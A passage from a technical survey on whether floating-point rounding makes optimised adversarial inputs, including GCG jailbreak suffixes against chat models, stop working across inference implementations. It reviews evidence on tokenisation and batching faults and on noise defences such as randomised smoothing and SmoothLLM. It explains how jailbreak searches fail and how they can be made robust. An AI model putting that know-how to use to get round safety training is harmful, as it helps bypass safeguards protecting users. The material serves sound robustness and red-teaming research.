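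The errors are also not normally distributed. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that the logit changes caused by batching come in whole steps of the number format, and that about half of them are exactly zero in FP16 and BF16. Large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. In the dense model of Yu and colleagues, the largest of 512 differences in one direction would typically be between 3.4 and 6.9 standard deviations, assuming a symmetric distribution. In their mixture-of-experts model, the largest difference was 67 standard deviations. If a candidate's low loss depends on an unusual choice of experts, its advantage could disappear completely in another implementation.

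Selection and thin margins can also combine. If hundreds of candidates are just short of the boundary and the search stops at the first one that appears to cross it, that candidate may have crossed only because of a rounding error, in which case its exact score still falls short.

### Long targets

An attack on a language model often requires the model to output a whole sequence of tokens. If each of 20 required tokens has a 1% chance of changing in the second implementation, and the changes are independent, the probability that all 20 stay the same is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 100 tokens, it is about 37%.

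In practice, the risk is unlikely to be the same for every token. A target with 19 secure tokens and one weak token that flips 18% of the time has the same 82% chance of surviving. Survival therefore depends on how many tokens have thin margins, and a long target has more opportunities to include one. Such a token may not show in the total loss, which sums the losses of all the tokens.

Whether an attack fails also depends on how success is tested. If the test requires the exact target phrase, a single flip makes the attack fail. A judge that reads the whole answer may accept different wording, so the attack may succeed even though the two implementations produce different texts.

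### Images at the decision boundary

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) give the clearest demonstration that rounding can decide whether an adversarial input works. They wanted to refute a verifier, a program meant to prove that no small change to an image can alter its classification, so they needed images for which the proof was only just valid.

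They trained two small networks, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They adjusted the brightness of each test image to a level at which the verifier declared the network robust, but would not if the image were about one ten-millionth darker. They then searched the allowed range of changes for the version of the image with the smallest margin. Finally, they added random changes of up to 0.0000002 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) to patches of this image and kept those that reduced the margin in the implementation under test.

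Tiny changes to an input would not matter in exact arithmetic, but each one produces a new set of rounding errors. Jia and Rinard checked this by changing a single pixel value by up to one millionth. The logits fluctuated irregularly even though no unit in the network switched on or off, so the fluctuation must have come from rounding.

They repeated the procedure for five PyTorch implementations that use the same weights but compute the convolutional layers differently. The table shows how many of 32 images from each dataset led to a misclassification that the verifier had ruled out.

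| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total, the procedure succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. The procedure succeeded in all 35 cases where the margin before the random changes was below 0.00000083. In 18 of those, the implementation misclassified the image before Jia and Rinard added any random changes, because its arithmetic differed from the verifier's.

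Jia and Rinard observe that different implementations have different errors, which suggests that each has its own adversarial images and needs a separate search. The differing success counts fit this view, but the paper doesn't report how images found for one implementation performed on the other four.

The experiment proves that inputs sensitive to rounding exist, but not that ordinary attacks produce them. Jia and Rinard worked hard to find images within about a millionth of the boundary, and most of their failures came from not getting close enough. Nothing about an ordinary attack makes it end that close. If the margins of its successful inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of one millionth against the attacker would undo only one success in a million. To find out whether rounding breaks ordinary attacks, researchers have to generate inputs without regard to rounding and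 then change only the arithmetic.

### Ordinary attacks under different arithmetic

Experiments on image classifiers give little support to the idea that rounding differences are enough to break optimised inputs. *Defending with Errors* (2022) ran MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers in BF16 and attacked them with single-step, projected gradient descent and minimum-change methods. The BF16 versions were as vulnerable as the 32-bit originals. A deliberately inaccurate multiplier, with errors orders of magnitude larger than those of BF16, reduced the success rate of projected gradient descent from 100% to 31% for inputs optimised on the exact model. Arithmetic errors can evidently break optimised inputs, but the BF16 errors in these classifiers were too small to do so.

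Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, changed only the order of addition. They began with a linear classifier that adds 1,000 products in 64-bit arithmetic, and placed an input exactly on its decision boundary. In 1,000 identical runs on a GPU, the sum varied by up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction. They then moved the input away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². After 700 steps, none of the actual runs changed the classification any more, and after 2,400 steps, none of the simulated orders did. In FP32 and FP16, the order of addition also mattered only near the boundary, but within a wider band.

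They next studied graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation network. The standard software for these models adds up information from neighbouring nodes in an order that can vary from run to run. The table gives the number of correct classifications out of 500 for one such model, averaged over 100 trained copies, with the attack's ε set to 0.01. The targeted attack looks for inputs near the decision boundary.

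| Attack | Fixed order | Ordinary variation | Disturbed order | Estimated worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Projected gradient descent | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Targeted | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

Ordinary variation had no visible effect on these averages, even though Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran every input 10,000 times and counted it as misclassified if a single run was wrong. Accuracy fell only when they chose the order to cause errors, either by running a second program on the same GPU or by optimising the order directly. They report a largest drop of 4.6% from the second program, but the published counts for that case, 316 and 303, correspond to a drop of 4.1%, or 2.6 percentage points. The column with ordinary variation is the relevant one for ordinary attacks, and it suggests that rounding rarely determines whether they succeed.

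In this experiment, a change of order could also make an attack that had narrowly failed succeed. Across a large set of inputs, these gains and losses may roughly cancel, leaving the average success rate the same. But if an attacker keeps only the inputs that succeeded in the first implementation, any change in outcome must be a loss. Researchers should therefore track individual inputs as well as averages.

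The strongest evidence that rounding can break ordinary attacks comes from Pizarro and colleagues, who tracked a fixed set of successful inputs. They generated 100 adversarial recordings for each of several speech recognition models, each with its own target phrase, using the attack that penalises loud noise. They then ran the same recordings through the same model in a different number format. For models trained and attacked in FP32, the table shows the share of recordings that no longer produced the exact target phrase.

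| Model | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0% | 28% | 83% |
| Seq2seq | 0% | 48% | 77% |
| Transformer | 0% | 35% | 57% |
| Whisper | 0% | 72% | 61% |

BF16 did more damage to adversarial recordings than FP16 in three of the four models, as expected from its larger rounding errors. Accuracy on ordinary speech hardly changed. The CTC model got 2.04% of words wrong on clean recordings in FP32 and FP16, and 2.05% in BF16. One exception in the wider study was a seq2seq model trained in FP16, which made twice as many errors on ordinary speech when it ran in BF16. Some adversarial recordings may have failed in that combination because the model had become less accurate in general.

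The results for the CTC model also show the effect of long targets. In BF16 it got only 26% of the target words wrong, but 83% of the phrases failed. All its error rates are multiples of 1/486, which suggests that the 100 phrases contained 486 words, or just under five each. If errors were independent and affected 26% of words, about 76% of phrases of that length would fail, which is fairly close to the observed 83%.

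Whisper's failures look different from the CTC model's. In FP16, 72% of Whisper's phrases failed, and the number of word errors was 79% of the number of target words, so the failed phrases must have been wrong almost from beginning to end. Whisper generates text token by token, so an early change can alter everything that follows. The CTC model labels short stretches of audio without depending on its own earlier output. For a model like Whisper, the chance that the first few tokens stay correct may matter more than the length of the phrase.

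Thin margins would explain why these recordings are so fragile, and the published figures support this explanation. Pizarro and colleagues started from the finished recordings and ran a second attack, which shapes the noise to make it harder for people to hear. The noise became quieter overall for seven of the twelve combinations of model and training format, and louder for the other five. In all five louder cases, fewer recordings failed after a change of format. For Whisper trained in FP32, for example, the failure rate in BF16 fell from 61% to 29%. In five of the seven quieter cases, more recordings failed, and in the other two the failure rates were above 90% with both attacks. An attacker who accepts more noise can presumably obtain a larger margin, but the paper doesn't report the margins, so this evidence is indirect.

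Optimising for all three formats at once removed the weakness. In a test with German speech and CTC models, every recording found this way produced its target phrase, with noise about 1 to 2.4 decibels louder than before. Inputs that work in every format therefore exist and are not much harder to find. The original search did not find them because its objective did not reward inputs for working in more than one format.

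The difference between the speech and image results probably has several causes. The speech attack needs an exact phrase, while an image attack needs only one wrong label. The speech attack also penalises noise, which pushes it towards thin margins, although *Defending with Errors* found that BF16 didn't help against a minimum-change attack on images either. The speech models are also much larger, so rounding errors pass through more layers.

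Switching from FP32 to BF16 is also a larger change than many in practice. Two BF16 implementations of the same model round many values identically, and these shared errors cancel when the outputs are compared. The failure rates for speech are therefore not a good estimate of how often inputs fail when moved from Transformers to vLLM in the same format.

### Evidence from language models

The closest test for language models is by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*. They ran the same weights in BF16 and FP16 and searched for inputs that the model refused in one format and answered in the other. The search succeeded in 68% of cases for Llama-2 7B, 78% for Guanaco 7B, 94% for Vicuna-7B and 96% for Mistral-7B. Rounding can therefore determine whether a safety-trained model refuses a request. However, the search rewarded disagreement between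 the formats, so these rates have the same limitation as Jia and Rinard's images.

The comparison with ordinary GCG, which optimises for only one format, is more informative. Wang and colleagues report that their method found 1.4 times as many disagreements as GCG on Vicuna-7B and 8.5 times as many on Llama-2-7B. Dividing their success rates by these factors implies that GCG produced a disagreement in about two-thirds of cases on Vicuna-7B and about a tenth on Llama-2-7B. If these estimates are right, text optimised for one format can be quite sensitive to the number format, and the sensitivity varies greatly between models.

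But they may overstate how often a finished input fails. The new method checks for disagreement after every step and counts a case as a success if it finds any. A search that starts with refusals and ends with compliance has to cross the boundary between them, so it may produce a fragile input on the way even if the final one is far from the boundary. If Wang and colleagues scored GCG in the same way, two-thirds is the share of searches that produced a disagreement at some step, not the share of final inputs that would break. Their test also looks for refusal phrases in the first sentence, where a single changed token can change the result.

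Pape and colleagues compared whole implementations by running the same weights in Transformers and five inference engines, all in FP16 with greedy decoding and one request at a time. On JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to make models give harmful answers, the attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 51.8% in vLLM and varied by 8.9 percentage points between implementations. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently, with a rate of 2% in vLLM.

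Rounding cannot account for all of the 8.9 points, because some engines also changed the prompt or the decoding settings by default. After Pape and colleagues aligned these, numerical effects on accuracy remained but varied in size and direction. For example, turning off the reuse of cached prompts raised the same model's GPQA score by 3.5 points in one engine and lowered it by 0.5 points in another. Pape and colleagues did not separate numerical effects from the effects of default settings in the jailbreak results. They also did not optimise prompts in one engine and then move them to another, so their experiment shows how a benchmark's success rate varies, but not how many optimised inputs survive.

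Rounding can also affect the success of prompts that nobody has optimised. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes attempts to reproduce an earlier jailbreak study in BF16, with 49 runs per prompt. Although the model should always have chosen its most probable token, identical runs occasionally gave different outputs, so some prompts succeeded on only some of their runs. A researcher who saw such a prompt fail once on a new engine might blame the engine, although the prompt would also have failed on some runs in the original one.

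No published study appears to have run a controlled experiment on whether rounding differences break optimised inputs for language models. Such an experiment would rescore finished inputs from an ordinary search, with their tokens fixed, after changing only the number format, the batch size or the engine. Each input would need several runs under every condition, with the margin recorded at each target token. If rounding is the cause, failures should be concentrated among inputs with small margins and largely disappear when both implementations use FP32. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reports no token flips from batching in 32,640 steps in FP32, although it did not test optimised inputs.

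Attack success rates cannot replace such an experiment, because an input counts as one success whether its weakest target token has a margin of 0.1 or 2.

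## The case that failed attacks usually have other causes

Researchers who move an optimised input to a second implementation often change more than the arithmetic. The new implementation may use a different chat template, tokenise the text differently or sample its output at random, and the search that produced the input may also have been flawed. Such problems can make a clearly successful attack fail outright, whereas a rounding difference usually matters only if the input was already close to the decision boundary.

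### A local copy and a hosted service

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *JailbreakBench*, which introduced the benchmark Pape and colleagues later used. They ran some open models both on their own computers and through Together AI, a commercial hosting service, using greedy decoding and answers of 150 tokens. Results differed for some models, particularly the chat model Vicuna and the safety filter Llama Guard, but the attack success rate changed by at most 1% to 3%.

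A hosting service probably uses different kernels, batch sizes and hardware from a researcher's own machine, and it may also use different settings. The comparison therefore covers most sources of rounding differences at once, and together they hardly changed the average.

However, a small change in the average can hide many changes in individual results. The benchmark has 100 requests, so a drop of two points could mean that two inputs stopped working, or that twelve stopped working and ten others started. Chao and colleagues don't report results for individual inputs, but their success rates suggest a rough limit. GCG succeeded on 80 of the 100 requests with Vicuna. If successes and failures both flipped at a rate r, the service would lose 80r successes and gain 20r, a net loss of 60r. A drop of three points would then mean r = 5%, with four successes lost and one gained. For the service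 to lose 20 successes, at least 17 of the 20 failed inputs would have to start working, which seems unlikely. (This is an illustration, since the paper doesn't say which attacks showed the differences.)

These models are old, and their answers were short. Pape and colleagues found a spread of 8.9 points with a newer reasoning model, though some of their engines also changed the prompt or the decoding settings.

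### Inputs that survive larger changes

Many optimised inputs keep working after changes far larger than rounding differences. Zou and colleagues used GCG to find single suffixes that work for many requests, including requests not used in the search. Changing the request alters the logits much more than changing the reduction order does.

Some inputs even work on other models. Chao and colleagues tested suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna against two of OpenAI's models. The suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 has different weights, so the inputs that worked on it can't have depended on the last bits of Vicuna's arithmetic. The other inputs may still have been fragile, because failure on a different model is weak evidence of the margin by which they worked on Vicuna.

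The same suffixes also show how an attack can stop working for reasons unrelated to numerical error. After Chao and colleagues published the suffixes, the success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the models. A researcher who repeated the test without knowing this might have blamed a change in the serving implementation.

### A missing white-space token

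Small mistakes in handling tokens can greatly weaken a search. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate the safety of language models, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Llama 2 begins every answer with a white-space token, which the tokeniser doesn't add to the target automatically. They ran the attack once with this token at the start of the target and once without it.

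After 250 iterations, the success rate was 91% when the target began with the white-space token and 63% when it didn't. Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 99.9% at the start of its answer. If the target starts directly with a word, that word has a probability of at most 0.1% and adds at least ln(1000), or about 6.9, to the loss. The search then has to find an input that stops the model from beginning with white space, which is much harder than changing the first word. A missing token is easy to overlook because programs often remove white space when they convert tokens to text.

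With 100 requests per run, the 28-point gap is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But both runs searched for new inputs, and neither moved a finished input to another implementation. The experiment shows that a tiny fault can weaken an attack, but not how often such faults explain failed transfers. Faults and rounding can also combine to make a transfer fail. The correct version reached losses less than half as high, so inputs from the faulty version probably had smaller margins and were more vulnerable to rounding.

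Beyer and colleagues also varied the setup for the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each row after the first changes one part of the reference setup.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template, strict token filter, BF16 | 77% |
| Hugging Face's chat template | 85% |
| Token filter from a standard GCG program | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit integer weights | 71% |
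| No system prompt | 47% |

Each rate has a standard error of four to five points, so only the run without a system prompt differs clearly from the reference. The 8-bit weights are the only numerical change in the table. They are much coarser than BF16 but lowered the rate by six points, which could be chance. Because the search ran on the 8-bit model, this row doesn't show whether inputs found in BF16 would still work in 8 bits.

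### Token boundaries and padding

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox from the same research group, corrects several faults in existing attack programs. One is that the search can return a sequence of tokens that nobody can produce by typing. For example, if a prompt ends with the token "note" and the search adds the token "book", a server that receives the text "notebook" may encode it as a single token. The model then evaluates a different input from the one the search found.

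Existing programs check whether an optimised suffix can be typed by converting it to text and back, which misses merges between the suffix and the text around it. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, it rejected 56.4% of the candidates, compared with 54.7% for the standard filter, and the difference affected 94% of the runs. About 4% of the candidates that passed the standard filter, and in some cases up to 15%, therefore could not be produced by typing. Such an input can work when a researcher passes its token IDs to one implementation but fail when another receives it as text, however precise the arithmetic is.

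The toolbox also corrects chat templates, end-of-turn tokens and limits on text length. Together, its tokenisation fixes raised GCG's success rate by up to 28%. This result comes from the same group and the same model, Llama 2, as the white-space result, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Another fault appears when a program processes prompts of different lengths together. *AdversariaLLM* compares greedy answers from the standard generation function in Transformers with the same model's answers when it processes one prompt at a time. The table shows the average number of tokens the two shared before diverging.

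| Model | Standard batching | Corrected batching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.3 | 52.2 |
| Zephyr 7B R2D2 | 0.5 | 110.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 54.5 | 45.6 |

With Zephyr, the very first token changed, which rounding alone would rarely cause. In the earlier example of switching GPUs in BF16, about 0.3% of tokens flipped, so the first difference would appear after roughly 300 tokens on average. A researcher who optimised inputs one at a time and tested them in a batch could therefore see many failures that look numerical but come from the batching code.

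The correction made agreement slightly worse for Phi-3-mini, and even corrected answers diverged fairly early. Some of the remaining differences may well be due to rounding. The toolbox lists numerical differences between batch sizes as a reason attacks can still give slightly different results on different hardware.

### Successes that were never real

An input may seem to stop working in a second implementation because it never worked in the first. Some studies test every input the search tries and count a request as a success if any of them works, while others test only the final input. Beyer and colleagues warn that testing every input gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

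Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the search tests 250 inputs. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The actual chance would be lower, because the answers are similar and the judge tends to treat similar answers alike. But when a second implementation words the answer slightly differently, the judge may correctly classify it as a failure. The attack then appears to have failed because of a numerical difference, although it had not succeeded on the first implementation either.

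Random decoding can have a similar effect. If an input gives the target phrase a probability of 60%, greedy decoding always produces the phrase, but an engine that samples from the same probabilities will miss it 40% of the time.

### Gradients that round to zero

Rounding can also make an attack fail within a single implementation, before it produces an input to transfer. The usual loss for an attack on a classifier is the cross-entropy −ln p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to a logit is p₁ − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for any other class i.

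With two classes, p₁ − 1 equals −p₂. The gradient with respect to the input x is therefore

p₂ · ∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁), with p₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(z₁ − z₂)).

The first factor, p₂, shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident. The second gives the direction that helps the wrong class most. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so the shrinking wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic. But in floating-point arithmetic, p₂ can become small enough to round to zero. The sign of the gradient is then zero too, and the input doesn't move.

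The direction can go wrong even earlier. Once the correct class leads by more than about 17.3 logits, p₁ rounds to exactly 1 in FP32 and p₁ − 1 becomes zero, while p₂ is still far above zero. A program that computes the two derivatives separately is left with p₂∇ₓz₂. This would raise the logit of the wrong class but ignore that of the correct class, which might rise even faster. (This threshold follows from the number format and isn't a published measurement.)

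Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found zero gradients in image classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In one example, the two logits were 49.218 and −48.582. The lead of 97.8 gives p₂ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, and the gradient was zero. For a similar image with a lead of 36.6, p₂ was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was nonzero.

They attribute the first result to underflow, which occurs when a number is too small for its format. FP32 can represent values down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but those below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ are *subnormal* and have fewer significant bits. Some hardware and software settings replace subnormal numbers with zero, which would explain the result. Two implementations with different settings could then differ in whether a search makes progress, even if they assign every finished input the same class.

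How often the gradient was zero depended on the model. Mahmood and colleagues tested 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles on classifiers trained only on clear examples. With a ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, the gradient at the attack's first step was zero for all 1,000 images. With a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for all the marked bubbles but none of the empty ones, and with a linear classifier it was never zero.

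As a result, the ResNet-20 appeared completely secure, classifying every image correctly even when the attack could change each pixel to any value. With that much freedom, an attacker could replace an empty bubble with a filled one, so the attack must have missed inputs that would have worked. Mahmood and colleagues then used the difference between the two logits as the loss, which removes the tiny factor p₂. Accuracy under attack fell to 50% when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range, and to zero without a limit. For the linear classifier, the two losses gave the same results.

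GCG is less likely to suffer from this problem because it optimizes for a chosen target. When a target token is improbable, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is close to −1. The derivative approaches zero only when the token is very likely, and by then the search has largely succeeded.

### Rescaling the loss

Another remedy keeps the cross-entropy but reduces the model's confidence before computing it. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, use the loss

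CE(T · z / Δ, y),

where CE is the cross-entropy, z the list of logits, y the correct class and Δ the lead of the highest logit over the second highest. The program treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After rescaling, the lead is always T, however confident the model was. With two classes, the factor in front of the gradient changes from p₂ to

(T / Δ) / (1 + exp(T)).

For the ballot with a lead of 97.8 and T = 1, this is about 0.003 instead of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³.

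An earlier version of the method, from 2023, always used T = 1. The newer one recalculates T at every step to make this factor as large as possible, so that a rounding error of a given size has the least effect. The formula gives a best value of about 1.28 for two classes, which makes the factor only 3.5% larger than T = 1 does. In the experiments, the two versions gave accuracies within 0.2 points of each other for every model tested.

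Switching from ordinary cross-entropy to the newer loss lowered the measured accuracy of most defended image classifiers by less than four percentage points. But one model's accuracy under attack fell from 79.1% to 40.1%, which means cross-entropy had made it seem almost twice as robust as it was.

The improvement may not come entirely from better rounding. With more than two classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which could help the search even in exact arithmetic. Running the attack with the ordinary loss in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects. If rounding was the cause, much of the improvement should also appear in that run.

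### Successes that the search discards

A search can also find a working input and then fail to return it. Projected gradient descent might cross the decision boundary at step 12 and drift back by step 20. If the program returns only the last input, the attack counts as a failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reported this fault in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks at the time: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Returning the best input found at any step fixes it.

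They also describe a related problem in AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. If AutoAttack finds no working input, it returns the original image. A researcher who tests the returned images on a second implementation may then count this image as an attack that failed to transfer, although the attack never worked on the first implementation.

Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic checks for these and other faults:

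| Indicator | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the input |
| Silent success | The last input fails, but an earlier one worked |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
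| Transfer failure | The input works on the model used for the search but not on the target model |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The search fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input |

The ballot attack on the ResNet-20 would trigger the first and last of these. Incomplete optimisation has also affected published work. Two evaluations of defences used only seven and ten steps of projected gradient descent, and later tests showed that the defences were weaker than reported.

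The check for transfer failure comes closest to testing for differences between implementations, but it can't identify the cause of a failure because a thin margin, a wrong template or a merged token would each trigger it.

### Scoring every input on both implementations

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same search on implementations A and B, with the same requests and target tokens, and scoring every resulting input on both. If inputs from A work on both implementations and inputs from B fail on both, the problem is in B's search. If inputs work only on the implementation that produced them, the two implementations score the same input differently.

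Three further tests would show whether rounding explains that difference: rescoring A's inputs in A at another batch size, scoring them in both implementations in FP32, and scoring them in A with random noise added to the logits. The noise should be as large as the measured difference between A and B, and its only purpose is to test how fragile an input is.

The table lists each explanation's predictions. "Lucky rounding" refers to the winner's curse in a search with rounding errors. A function difference could be a different template or attention mask in B.

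| Test | Thin margins | Lucky rounding | Function difference | Faulty search in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's inputs on A | Work | Work | Work | Work |
| A's inputs on B | Some with small margins fail | Margins shrink on average | Some with large margins fail | Work |
| B's inputs on A | Some with small margins fail | Margins shrink on average | Some with large margins fail | Mostly fail |
| B's inputs on B | Work | Work | Work | Mostly fail |
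| A's inputs on A, new batch size | Some with small margins fail | Margins shrink on average | Work | Work |
| A's inputs in FP32 | A and B almost always agree | A and B almost always agree, with smaller margins | A and B still disagree | Work on both |
| A's inputs on A, with noise | Fail about as often as on B | Average margin stays the same | Fail less often than on B | Work |

The noise test can distinguish lucky rounding from margins that are merely thin. Noise with an average of zero raises a margin as often as it lowers it. But if lucky rounding helped an input succeed in A, scoring it in B removes that advantage, so its margin should shrink on average. In the FP32 test, an input that succeeded because of BF16 rounding may fail in both implementations, so whether A and B agree is more informative than whether the attack still works.

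Several causes may be present at once, and some tests can confuse them. For example, a padding fault may appear only at certain batch sizes, so it could be mistaken for a rounding error. Using prompts of equal length would avoid this. The researchers should also save the exact token IDs and score those first, then submit the same inputs as text. Inputs that fail only as text point to a tokenisation problem.

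Adding noise can also predict each input's chance of failing. If rounding is responsible, an input that fails in 30% of noisy runs should have roughly a 30% chance of failing in B. Frequent failures in B among inputs that almost never fail in the noisy runs would point to another cause. Drawing the noise from the measured differences would be best, because a normal distribution has too few extreme values.

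Success rates from small benchmarks are imprecise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%. Two independent rates near 50% from samples of this size would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically clear. Running the same 150 inputs on both implementations and comparing the results for each input is much more sensitive. If 12 inputs worked only in A and none worked only in B, the rates would differ by eight points. But a split this one-sided would occur about once in 2,000 experiments if changes in either direction were equally likely.

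## Does added noise make a model robust?

If small numerical changes can stop some optimised inputs from working, a developer might add larger random changes on purpose. Noise added during training affects the weights, but the developer can switch it off afterwards, so the finished model stays deterministic. If noise is added while the model is in use, it changes the calculation for every request, so the same input can get different answers.

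Noise added as a defence is usually much larger than rounding error. A well-known defence for image classifiers adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixel values between 0 and 1. Storing a value between 0.5 and 1 in BF16 changes it by at most 0.002, which is 1/256 of that standard deviation. In FP32, the fraction is about 1 in 17 million. Some defences add far smaller noise to the scores that a model reports, and that noise can be similar in size to rounding error.

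### Noise in training

Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, add normally distributed noise to the first layer of an image classifier during training. They calculate approximately how the noise spreads through the later layers, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation s for the score of each class. Part of their loss rewards a high probability that the correct class k beats another class i:

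Φ((μ_k − μ_i) / √(s_k² + s_i²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If both standard deviations are 1, the correct class wins 64% of the time with a lead of 0.5 and 92% of the time with a lead of 2. Without noise it would win every time with either lead, and this part of the loss would give training no reason to widen the margin.

Arous and colleagues then removed the noise and attacked the finished models with projected gradient descent. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, models trained with more noise were more robust but less accurate on clean images. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, has the same trade-off. When training could also adjust the amount of noise, the standard deviation fell from 1.9 but settled at 0.7 rather than zero, even though noise makes the task harder.

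These networks were small, and the experiments weren't meant as a quantitative comparison with adversarial training. A wide margin in the scores also doesn't guarantee a long distance to the decision boundary. A network can reduce the relative effect of noise in its first layer by increasing that layer's weights, but this also amplifies small changes to pixels. Such a model therefore has to be attacked to test its robustness, like any other model.

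### Randomised smoothing

The best argument for adding noise when a model is run comes from a method with a mathematical guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common class.

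Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

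The proof uses the classifier f that would be easiest to attack, given these probabilities. With two classes, its decision boundary is a flat plane. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the plane is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from x. An attacker who moves the image 0.4 towards the plane reduces the share of correct votes to about 68.5%, so g still gives the right answer. At 0.64, the vote is tied. The bound is tight because nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f.

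A linear classifier's boundary is a flat plane. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing such a classifier changes none of its classifications, and that R equals the true distance to the boundary. Smoothing therefore measures the classifier's robustness without increasing it. Noise can increase robustness only where the boundary is irregular, for example where a thin sliver of a wrong class comes close to x but contains few of the noisy copies.

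Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train f with noise of the same size as the noise they add in use. This noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the image a distance of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. Random noise spreads over all directions, so very little of it points towards the boundary.

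### What a certificate covers and costs

A certificate covers one image, one measure of distance and the smoothed classifier g. It doesn't protect f when f runs without the vote, and it doesn't cover a rotation that changes the pixels by more than R. It guarantees only that the class stays the same, so g can have a certified wrong answer. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

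Cohen and colleagues report the following results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one listed.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
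| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise makes larger radii possible, but it also destroys detail that f needs.

Certifying a radius also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates a lower bound from samples. If all n noisy copies get the same class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100 this is 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. Raising n to 100,000 raises the bound to 0.99993, but the radius only to 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one GPU.

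Classifying an image without certifying it is faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can move an image to a point just inside the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied and the program will often abstain.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to a prompt by changing characters rather than pixels. The defence makes N copies of the prompt and alters a random q% of the characters in each. It may insert new characters, replace existing ones, or overwrite a continuous patch. The language model answers every copy, a judge program classifies each answer as harmful or not, and the defence returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

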